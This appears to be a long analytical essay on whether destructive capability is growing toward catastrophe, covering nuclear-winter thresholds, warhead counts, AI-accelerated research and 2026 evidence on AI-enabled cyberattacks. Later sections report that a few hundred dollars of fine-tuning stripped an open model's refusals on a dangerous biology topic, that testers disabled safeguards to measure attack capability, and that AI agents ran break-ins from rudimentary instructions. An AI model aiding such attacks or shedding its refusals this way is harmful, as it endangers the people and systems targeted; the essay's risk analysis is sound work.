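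The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he argued that centuries of great technical change have not produced a lasting rise in the share of people who die in wars. Attackers and defenders both adopt new technology, so their gains largely cancel out. On this view, people who expect the next invention to shift the balance between attack and defence need to explain why so many earlier ones did not.

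Dupuy's and Clauset's findings partly support Tabarrok. Dispersion offset most of the growth in firepower, and wars did not get larger as weapons grew more powerful. But if it takes another century to tell whether the long peace is more than luck, the same record cannot show that the balance between weapons and defence has stayed constant. Low death tolls since 1945 may also be due more to restraint than to defence. No country can stop a large nuclear missile attack. The main protection has been each side's fear of retaliation, and if that fear failed, past death rates would be no guide to the losses.

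The missile example shows another problem with Tabarrok's argument, which is that damage can grow while the offence-defence balance stays constant. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attacking. It concludes that a single verdict on whether offence or defence has the advantage is probably not very useful. The extent of damage matters most for destructive capability, and steady success rates are least reassuring on that measure.

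### What cannot disperse

A soldier in the Second World War had about 45,000 square metres of ground, while a resident of Manhattan has about 37. Cities exist because people gain from living and working close together, so a population that dispersed like an army would give up much of what it was trying to protect. Dispersal would also not protect people from harm that spreads through the atmosphere, such as a loss of sunlight and harvests after a nuclear war.

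Even armies may reach a limit on how far they can disperse. Under the 1964 rules, a Second World War corps given a hundred 20-kiloton weapons would need about 6,100 square miles, more than three times the area it had. Its reserves would then take over seven hours to drive across that area, nearly double the limit. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization acknowledged that dispersal on the scale nuclear war required might leave forces too scattered to be effective.

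Adaptation also takes time. According to the same historians, armies usually took about 20 years to master a new weapon, and this delay had not shortened over the preceding century even though inventions were arriving faster. They thought mastery also required experience of battle, which peacetime exercises and war games could not yet adequately replace. The armies of 1916 could learn from the Somme because most of their soldiers, and their countries, survived it.

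People can prepare for some dangers without suffering them first. Governments, for example, have negotiated treaties and built warning systems without fighting a nuclear war. But confidence that societies would recover from a first blow rests on limited experience. In his annex to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study, Theodore Ropp pointed out that the industrial countries that recovered from the world wars had massive help from undamaged regions. A global catastrophe might leave no region able to provide that help.

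## Where a catastrophic threshold lies

Whether any region could still help the others after a catastrophe depends on how bad the catastrophe was. The argument that destructive capability is growing towards disaster therefore needs a threshold as well as a trend. Writers have proposed three kinds:

- a physical tipping point, beyond which a natural system such as the climate shifts into a different state by itself
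- a count, such as the number of weapons that could kill a given share of humanity
- a political threshold, beyond which nobody can reliably control who uses a technology, or when

A tipping point exists whether or not anyone has found it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a climate model in which low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, warming the world by a further 8°C. The model is uncertain, but if it is right, a small rise in carbon dioxide near that level would do far more harm than the same rise at other levels.

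The death toll that counts as a catastrophe is a matter of choice. Researchers most often define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within months to years, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). Bostrom set the threshold at 15 per cent. Neither figure marks a natural boundary, and in a world of 8 billion people they differ by 400 million deaths.

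A political threshold can move without weapons becoming more destructive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state with truly effective missile defences could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defences were ready. Lemarchand cites a 1986 estimate that a long international crisis has a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to provoke a nuclear strike. Von Neumann started from a physical limit, the size of the Earth, but the failure he feared was also political. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for their own models also concern control.

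### How many warheads would cause a nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the best-studied proposed threshold. Nuclear explosions over cities would start large fires, and some of the soot could reach the upper atmosphere. There it would absorb sunlight, warm the surrounding air and rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and stay for years, making the surface colder, darker and drier and causing harvests to fail.

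Lemarchand takes one threshold, 2,000 warheads, from the climate models of the 1980s. He also cites two 2008 studies in which a regional war with about 100 warheads could cause a global catastrophe. He counted 23,360 warheads in the world in 2009, about 12 times the first threshold (he writes "almost eleven times", apparently a slip) and about 230 times the second. Estimates of how far humanity had passed the threshold therefore depend heavily on which figure is used.

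The two thresholds also mark different events. Lemarchand first says that 100 warheads could cause a "global catastrophe", but in the next sentence he treats the same number as enough for a nuclear winter. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that preliminary findings from the research that began in 2007 suggested a regional war could cool the world harmfully, but that this "would not constitute a nuclear winter per se". Part of the confusion comes from the term "nuclear winter", which *Public health and nuclear winter* defines in two ways. The strict definition requires cooling so severe that winter temperatures occur in summer, while the broader one includes moderate cooling, reduced rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. A hundred warheads might be enough to meet the broader definition but far too few to meet the strict one.

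Warheads are a poor unit for the nuclear winter threshold, because the cooling depends on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Suppose a severe winter takes 50 million tonnes of smoke. The threshold is 2,000 warheads if each sends up 25,000 tonnes on average, but 10,000 if each sends up 5,000 tonnes. The higher number is more than the world's armed forces now have available.

Nobody knows how much smoke each warhead would produce. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, covers each step from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and crops to the effects on society. Researchers understand the climate fairly well, but they know much less about how modern cities burn. Building materials have changed since the last great urban fires, and a blast wave can both put out flames and start new ones. The committee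 found that uncertainty accumulates across all these steps. If an estimate multiplies five quantities that could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32 when all the errors are in the same direction, and typically by a factor of about five when they are independent.

The committee described four wars that researchers could model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, and did not tie any of them to a particular outcome. The largest uses the same number of warheads as Lemarchand's older threshold. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, and some had assumed that countries would fire every warhead they had. The committee thought countries were more likely to fire about half.

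There may also be no sharp threshold. The committee notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. In the simplest case, if each equal layer of smoke lets through 37 per cent of the light that reaches it, the first layer removes 63 per cent of the original light, the second 23 per cent and the third 9 per cent. On such a curve, the early warheads do most of the damage, and the point at which cooling becomes a "winter" is largely a matter of definition. A tipping point is still possible further along the curve. The committee mentions that spreading snow and ice could reflect more sunlight and bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions.

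### The dispute over smoke

Ross finds broad agreement that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would send that much soot so high. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly concluded that it would, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a study from the first group, which estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They also cite a study by Jon Reisner, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleagues, which predicted less soot and milder effects.

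Ross attributes the split to institutional interests, though he says neither side has been politically neutral. If even a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own population, a first-strike strategy loses much of its appeal, and so might the weapons built for it. He may be right about the incentives, but a motive to doubt the result doesn't show that it is correct. Comparing several models under the same assumptions, as the National Academies recommend, would be a better test. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

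The newest modelling suggests that harm may not simply increase with the amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares a regional war producing 5 million tonnes of soot with a global war producing 150 million. Soot damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet light through, but it also blocks that light.

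| | Regional war, 5 million tonnes | Global war, 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer deaths in the first 10–15 years | 5,300–9,800 more | about 8,500 fewer |
| Skin-cancer deaths over the following century | up to 75,000 more | up to 17,000 fewer |

Xu and colleagues held the population at its 2000 level and left out deaths from the war and from famine, so the reduction after the larger war does not come from having fewer people alive. The larger war would still be far worse overall, because hunger would kill many more people than skin cancer. Estimates of ozone loss for the same amount of soot also differ between models. For 5 million tonnes, the estimated loss of the world's ozone was about 25 per cent in an earlier model and about 40 per cent in a 2025 model with more detailed chemistry.

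MacAskill and Moorhouse judge that a catastrophic nuclear winter "seems unlikely" even after a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals. They rely on Rodriguez (2019), who argued in *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?* that the two countries would mostly attack each other's nuclear forces. Missile silos and military bases contain much less fuel for fires than cities do. In a corrected version for the research group Rethink Priorities, she estimated that the exchange would produce about 30 million tonnes of smoke, with a 90 per cent range of 14 to 66 million. She estimated the chance of a severe nuclear winter at about 11 per cent, using a threshold of 50 million tonnes.

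"Unlikely" is a fair description of 11 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on the estimate of smoke. Before the corrections, Rodriguez's central estimate was 20 million tonnes and the chance of a severe winter was just under 1 per cent, so a 50 per cent increase in the smoke made a severe winter more than ten times as likely. The figure depends as much on the threshold. If a severe winter began at 30 million tonnes, the chance would be about 50 per cent, and at 66 million it would be about 5 per cent. Rodriguez also assumed that the research on nuclear winter was correct, so the risk would be lower if the weapons laboratories are right.

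Even for wars below the threshold, she expected an American–Russian war to cool the world by 1.6 to 4.2°C, reduce rain and snow by 9 to 24 per cent, and do substantial damage to agriculture. A war could therefore kill more than a tenth of humanity without causing a severe nuclear winter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic winter would be much more likely with arsenals many times larger, so they accept that a threshold exists but place it above the present stockpile.

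### Forty years of smaller stockpiles

Destructive capability, measured in warheads, has fallen a long way since the Cold War. The table's figures for 1986 and 2009 come from Lemarchand, and those for 2026 come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

| Year | Warheads | Multiple of 2,000 | Multiple of 100 |
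|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 (peak) | 70,586 | 35 | 710 |
| 2009 | 23,360 | 12 | 230 |
| January 2026, total | 12,187 | 6 | 120 |
| January 2026, available for use | 9,745 | 5 | 97 |

The total number of nuclear weapons fell by 83 per cent in 40 years, although the nuclear powers still knew how to build them and could have afforded more. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, and governments signed treaties to reduce their arsenals. The decline is strong evidence against the idea that destructive capability must keep rising, at least if capability means the weapons that states hold.

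The decline in the world's nuclear arsenal is limited evidence of safety, because the arsenal is still above both of Lemarchand's thresholds and political choices can be reversed. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) shows that the total fell from 12,241 to 12,187 during 2025, while the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,614 to 9,745. Russia added about 90 of these, China 20, and India and North Korea 10 each. The total fell only because countries dismantled retired warheads faster than they added new ones. Xu and colleagues write that the inventory has been level for the past 15 years, but they can hardly mean the total, which nearly halved between 2009 and 2026.

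Where the threshold lies also determines how much disarmament would be enough. Since 1986 the total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by an average of 4.3 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the total would fall below 2,000 in about 41 years and below 100 in about 109 years. For now this is hypothetical, because the number of usable warheads is rising.

### Technological adolescence

Lemarchand uses the term "technological adolescence" for the period in which an intelligent species can destroy itself. It could do so through war or terrorism, by ruining its environment, or by distributing resources so unequally that the tensions bring down its civilisation. He estimates that this period lasts about two centuries and compares it to the transition that followed the invention of farming and cities.

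Lemarchand bases his estimate of the transition's length on long-run social trends, including weapon lethality, population growth, military spending and the spread of democracy. He thinks they show a transition that began after the Second World War and could end in the second half of this century. That is at most 155 years, which he rounds up to "almost 200". But he also says the spread of democracy began 200 years ago and has another century to run, a total of 300 years. Two centuries is therefore a rough order of magnitude.

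It also assumes that the danger will pass when the trends level off. Population growth may well stop this century, but people will still know how to make nuclear weapons. If adolescence lasts as long as a species can destroy itself, it may never end. Lemarchand's idea makes more sense if adolescence ends when a species learns to control the means of destruction it still has. That threshold would be political, and population curves are a poor guide to when anyone will reach it.

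Lemarchand then assumes that the Earth is typical and treats 200 years as the minimum lifetime of a technological civilisation anywhere. This doesn't follow, because a species that can destroy itself throughout its adolescence might do so in the fiftieth year. Two hundred years could be a minimum only for the species that survive. Lemarchand notes that humans became detectable by radio at about the same time as they became able to destroy themselves, so a civilisation that failed early would also have a short detectable life.

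Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate how many detectable civilisations exist at once, and one simplified version multiplies their average lifetime in years by 1.5. Lemarchand's 200 years gives 300 civilisations in the galaxy, which he considers compatible with 50 years of unsuccessful searches. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, reasoned in the opposite direction, from the lack of contact to the lifetime. They assumed a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for 5 billion years and each producing one technological civilisation. If such a civilisation lasts L years, the average number in existence at any time is

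N = 1,000,000 × L ÷ 5,000,000,000 = L ÷ 5,000

If we are alone, N should be no more than about 1, so L should be no more than about 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions rather than a prediction. If only one planet in a hundred produced a civilisation, the bound would rise to 500,000 years.

With a lifetime of 200 years, their formula gives 0.04 civilisations and Lemarchand's gives 300. The results differ by a factor of 7,500 because the two calculations make different assumptions about planets and life. The lack of signals from space is therefore very weak evidence of how long a civilisation survives after it becomes able to destroy itself. We also can't use it to distinguish collapse from extinction, because a society that had gone back to farming without electricity wouldn't send signals either.

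### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

The death of a large share of humanity, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction are separate thresholds, and a disaster can reach one without reaching the next. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, well above the usual threshold for a catastrophe, but European towns, churches and kingdoms continued. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The epidemics, together with conquest, helped to destroy whole states, but many of the peoples survived.

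Extinction requires far more, because a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every kind of environment where people live and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly. Even if 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1960. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without crops, fish or foreign trade, and describes nuclear winter as unlikely to cause losses that extreme. Location would matter too. In the research they reviewed, Jehn and colleagues found that Australia appeared resilient to the widest range of global catastrophes, although it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries.

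The argument about thresholds fails when it uses evidence for one of these outcomes to claim another. Lemarchand's version begins with a count of warheads, moves to nuclear winter, and concludes that humanity would die out as the dinosaurs did. It gets from nuclear winter to extinction through a comparison with the impact of a comet some hundreds of kilometres wide. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide, so his comet would have thousands of times its volume. Some scholars think that a few human populations would survive even the impact of an asteroid that size. The climate models he cites may support a threshold for famine, but they don't support one for extinction.

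Confusing one threshold with another can produce large errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, that one such catastrophe in ten would end civilisation, and that one such collapse in a hundred would end in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then 1 in 10,000, so quoting the 10 per cent as the risk of extinction would overstate it a thousandfold. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat evidence that humanity would survive a nuclear war as proof that civilisation would survive, or that fewer than a billion people would die.

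Those who worry about extinction can reply that disasters may happen together. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. A pandemic that laboratories and hospitals could contain today might spread unchecked among hungry survivors who had neither. The threshold for extinction could therefore be much lower after a first catastrophe. This possibility is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it also makes the threshold harder to locate, because the threshold would depend on which disasters happened, in what order and how far apart.

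## Whether AI makes destructive capability grow faster

If disasters can combine, it matters whether new dangers arrive one at a time or together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires. Destructive technologies that might otherwise have appeared over a hundred years would then arrive within ten.

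### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two growth rates. Effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train the best models, adjusted for improvements in method, was growing about tenfold a year when they wrote. The computing power available to run the models was growing 2.5-fold a year, which gives a combined growth rate of 25-fold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of research, but once AI systems match the combined effort of human researchers, their growth largely determines how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades.

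Doubling research effort does not double progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries run out. A formula from growth economics allows for both effects:

growth rate of technology = k × Sᵃ ÷ Tᵇ

In this formula, S is research effort, T is the level of technology, and k is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a at 0.75 and b at 2.4. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to offset the rising difficulty of discovery, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By this formula, that gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

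They then allow for the laboratories and physical labour that research also needs, and raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The cautious scenario still exceeds it a thousandfold. (At this point they put the scenario's growth at ten-billion-fold, apparently a slip, since fivefold growth for ten years gives ten million.)

This large margin depends on the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try another, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because some experiments have to wait for others. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance just 13 times as fast, even if discoveries get no harder, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". With 10,000 times the effort, technology advances about eight times as fast. Historical data can't establish which formula is right, because research effort grew only about 20-fold between 1930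 and 2020, by the estimate they use.

### From faster research to more destructive weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite as a precedent the ten-thousandfold rise in the destructive power of the world's explosives from 1925 to its peak in the 1980s. Over sixty years, that is a doubling about every four and a half years. At ten times that rate, the total would have doubled every five or six months.

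That rise came from both the invention of nuclear weapons and decades of manufacturing them. Faster research would speed up invention but not necessarily manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that robots could eventually build more robots and factories, doubling industrial output every few years or even months, and that nuclear arsenals could grow with it. This is possible, but industrial capacity has not limited arsenals for a long time. Stockpiles have shrunk since the Cold War even though the world economy has grown.

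MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones, and machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule. They reply to sceptics that slow fields need not hold back average progress, since a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. That may support their claim about the average, but it weakens the link to such weapons, because a weapon depends on progress in particular fields. The argument is more worrying for biology, which is on both their list of fast fields and their list of dangers.

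MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about reaction time depends less on the formula. If the 20th century had run ten times as fast, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Even at three times the speed, the first test would have come just over two years after the discovery of fission. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a period of such rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years. They also say people could use the same progress for protection, for example to spot new pathogens early, if they start soon enough.

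### Dangerous knowledge from obedient machines

Nielsen thinks artificial superintelligence could be dangerous even if it always obeyed people. By superintelligence he means AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task and can also act in the physical world. Such AI would greatly deepen people's understanding of nature, and some of that understanding could include recipes for ruin. He therefore thinks many people are wrong to dismiss the risk from AI just because they do not believe machines will escape human control.

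Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that the refusals will last. People disagree about which truths are too dangerous and who should decide, while understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal that anyone can pursue. Armies and some open-source developers will not want such limits. Removing them may also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly released model far more helpful on a dangerous biological topic. Nielsen also argues that work on making AI obedient can increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

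One reader replied that developers could instead train AI not to create technologies that institutions cannot keep up with. The reader added that people had often foreseen such dangers early. For example, the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came well before the discovery of fission. Training AI this way would help if nearly all powerful systems followed the rule, but Nielsen argues that some will not.

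Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will adapt as problems appear, by controlling equipment and involving police and intelligence agencies. He accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working for a while. But he thinks some changes come too suddenly, and cites Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off.

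Nuclear weapons also provide an argument against Nielsen. He reports that the weapon designer Theodore Taylor thought a bomb could be very simple to design, and that at least two people later produced plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Since knowing how to design a bomb was not enough to build one, Nielsen's conclusion depends on AI also being able to overcome physical obstacles, as his definition of superintelligence assumes.

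### Why machine-learning scaling laws do not measure destruction

The scaling laws of AI research describe prediction error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average error falls as developers use more computing power:

error = E + c ÷ Cᵇ

C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing can remove, and b and c are constants. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated the exponent at about 0.05. At that value, a thousand times more computing power removes 29 per cent of the removable error, and a million times more removes half of it.

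Getting from this curve to destructive capability would take at least three more measured relations:

- how a model's skill at a particular dangerous task changes as its prediction error falls
- how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it
- how far that extra know-how leads to a working weapon, given the materials, equipment and tests it also requires

A forecast of actual harm would need a fourth relation, for how defenders respond. Researchers can study the first relation by giving models of different sizes the same tasks, and the second by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. The third is much harder to study safely. If each relation were a power law, the exponents would multiply, so a single exponent of zero would make the overall exponent zero. This could happen, for example, if a group cannot obtain a necessary material and so gains nothing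 from a better model.

The link between error and skill can also be abrupt. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which have to succeed:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Steady improvement on the single steps of a task can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. A dangerous skill can therefore appear suddenly even while a model's prediction error falls smoothly, and nobody can predict from the error curve alone when it will appear.

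### Cyberattacks in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such a leap in 2026 when it tested models on simulated computer networks. In April, a model completed a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows their capability rather than what the public can get from them. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help, and that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

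Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. That forecast now looks too cautious, although a test network differs from a real target.

Real attacks had changed less by the autumn. In November three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers worked faster and more persistently at low cost, but exploited only known kinds of weakness. The officials thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they also found the attacks noisy and so easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

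This is evidence that attacks have become cheaper and more frequent, but not that the worst possible attack has become worse. It also suggests that attackers need less skill. Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and it broke in after 90 minutes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes a security specialist who thought that someone with no relevant skills could potentially have run another AI-assisted extortion attack. But researchers found basic mistakes in many early cases. In the attack the specialist discussed, the AI may have invented the address for the ransom payment.

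The word "preventable" is only partly reassuring for defenders, because many organisations had left the weaknesses unrepaired for years. The November findings may also soon be out of date, because they concerned attackers who often used cheap, openly available models. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the agency published a week later, is about the most advanced models.

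### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders use AI too. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The NCSC head also said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds fires. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for software, in which attackers benefit first and defenders later.

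In an older assessment, the NCSC expected AI in defence to offset the effect of AI in attack. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, has since explained why this may take time. An attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, which suits automation, and loses little if it fails. A defender has no such clear signal and works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's conclusion that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

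Code-breaking gives an example more favourable to defence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in that branch of cryptography, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages securely. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the expected effort to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack.

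Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery protected future users without harming current ones. Public review of a proposed standard is meant to catch such flaws before the standard is used. The same ability would help an attacker if it found a comparable flaw in a system already in use, and many criminal groups could afford the $100,000. Anthropic itself raises that possibility and says researchers need to decide in advance how to respond.

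The result also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that AI will speed up research most where reasoning alone is enough. But the time people need to check results is already becoming a limit. Anthropic's model took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

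### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also use tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. If a model could help experts create new and highly dangerous threats, it reached the "Critical" threshold and required safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had similar thresholds in 2025. Both companies revise these policies often.

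Extrapolating a trend line gives a predicted date for crossing a threshold, but the date depends on the chosen measure and curve. Testing a model requires no extrapolation because the model already exists, but this also means the test gives less warning. A test may underestimate a model's ability if testers do not draw it out fully, or overestimate how much the model would help real users, who might still get stuck. Results can also be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

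Companies can combine the two approaches by using a trend to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective training compute, or after six months of other improvements. At the tenfold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. Waiting six or seven months between assessments may be too long, because models in AISI's tests went from a first success on a weak network to repeated success on the hardest one in about eight months.

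A company's policy also covers only its own models, not the cheap open models used by many of the attackers described in the NCSC's November findings.

### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Physical bottlenecks matter least in software and mathematics, so the cyber evidence is a limited guide to other weapons. Suppose a weapons programme needs two years of design and eight years of producing materials, manufacture and testing. If AI makes the design a hundred times faster, the programme still takes just over eight years. To finish in about one year, the other work would also have to go eight times as fast.

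MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would choose better experiments, replace some with simulations, reuse old data and direct human workers, and that robots would later do the physical work. This would probably shorten many programmes considerably. But a simulation needs reliable data about the effect it simulates, and those data may not exist for a new kind of weapon, as the conflicting forecasts for the first atomic test showed.

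The bottlenecks affect states and small groups differently. A state can build factories and test sites, so AI might save it years. A small group has to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and better advice from AI does not hide its purchases or tests. Automated laboratories would weaken this protection, because a group would need fewer skilled helpers who might expose it. The sceptics' case would then depend more on control over materials and equipment, and on whether the companies that run such laboratories check what customers ask them to make.
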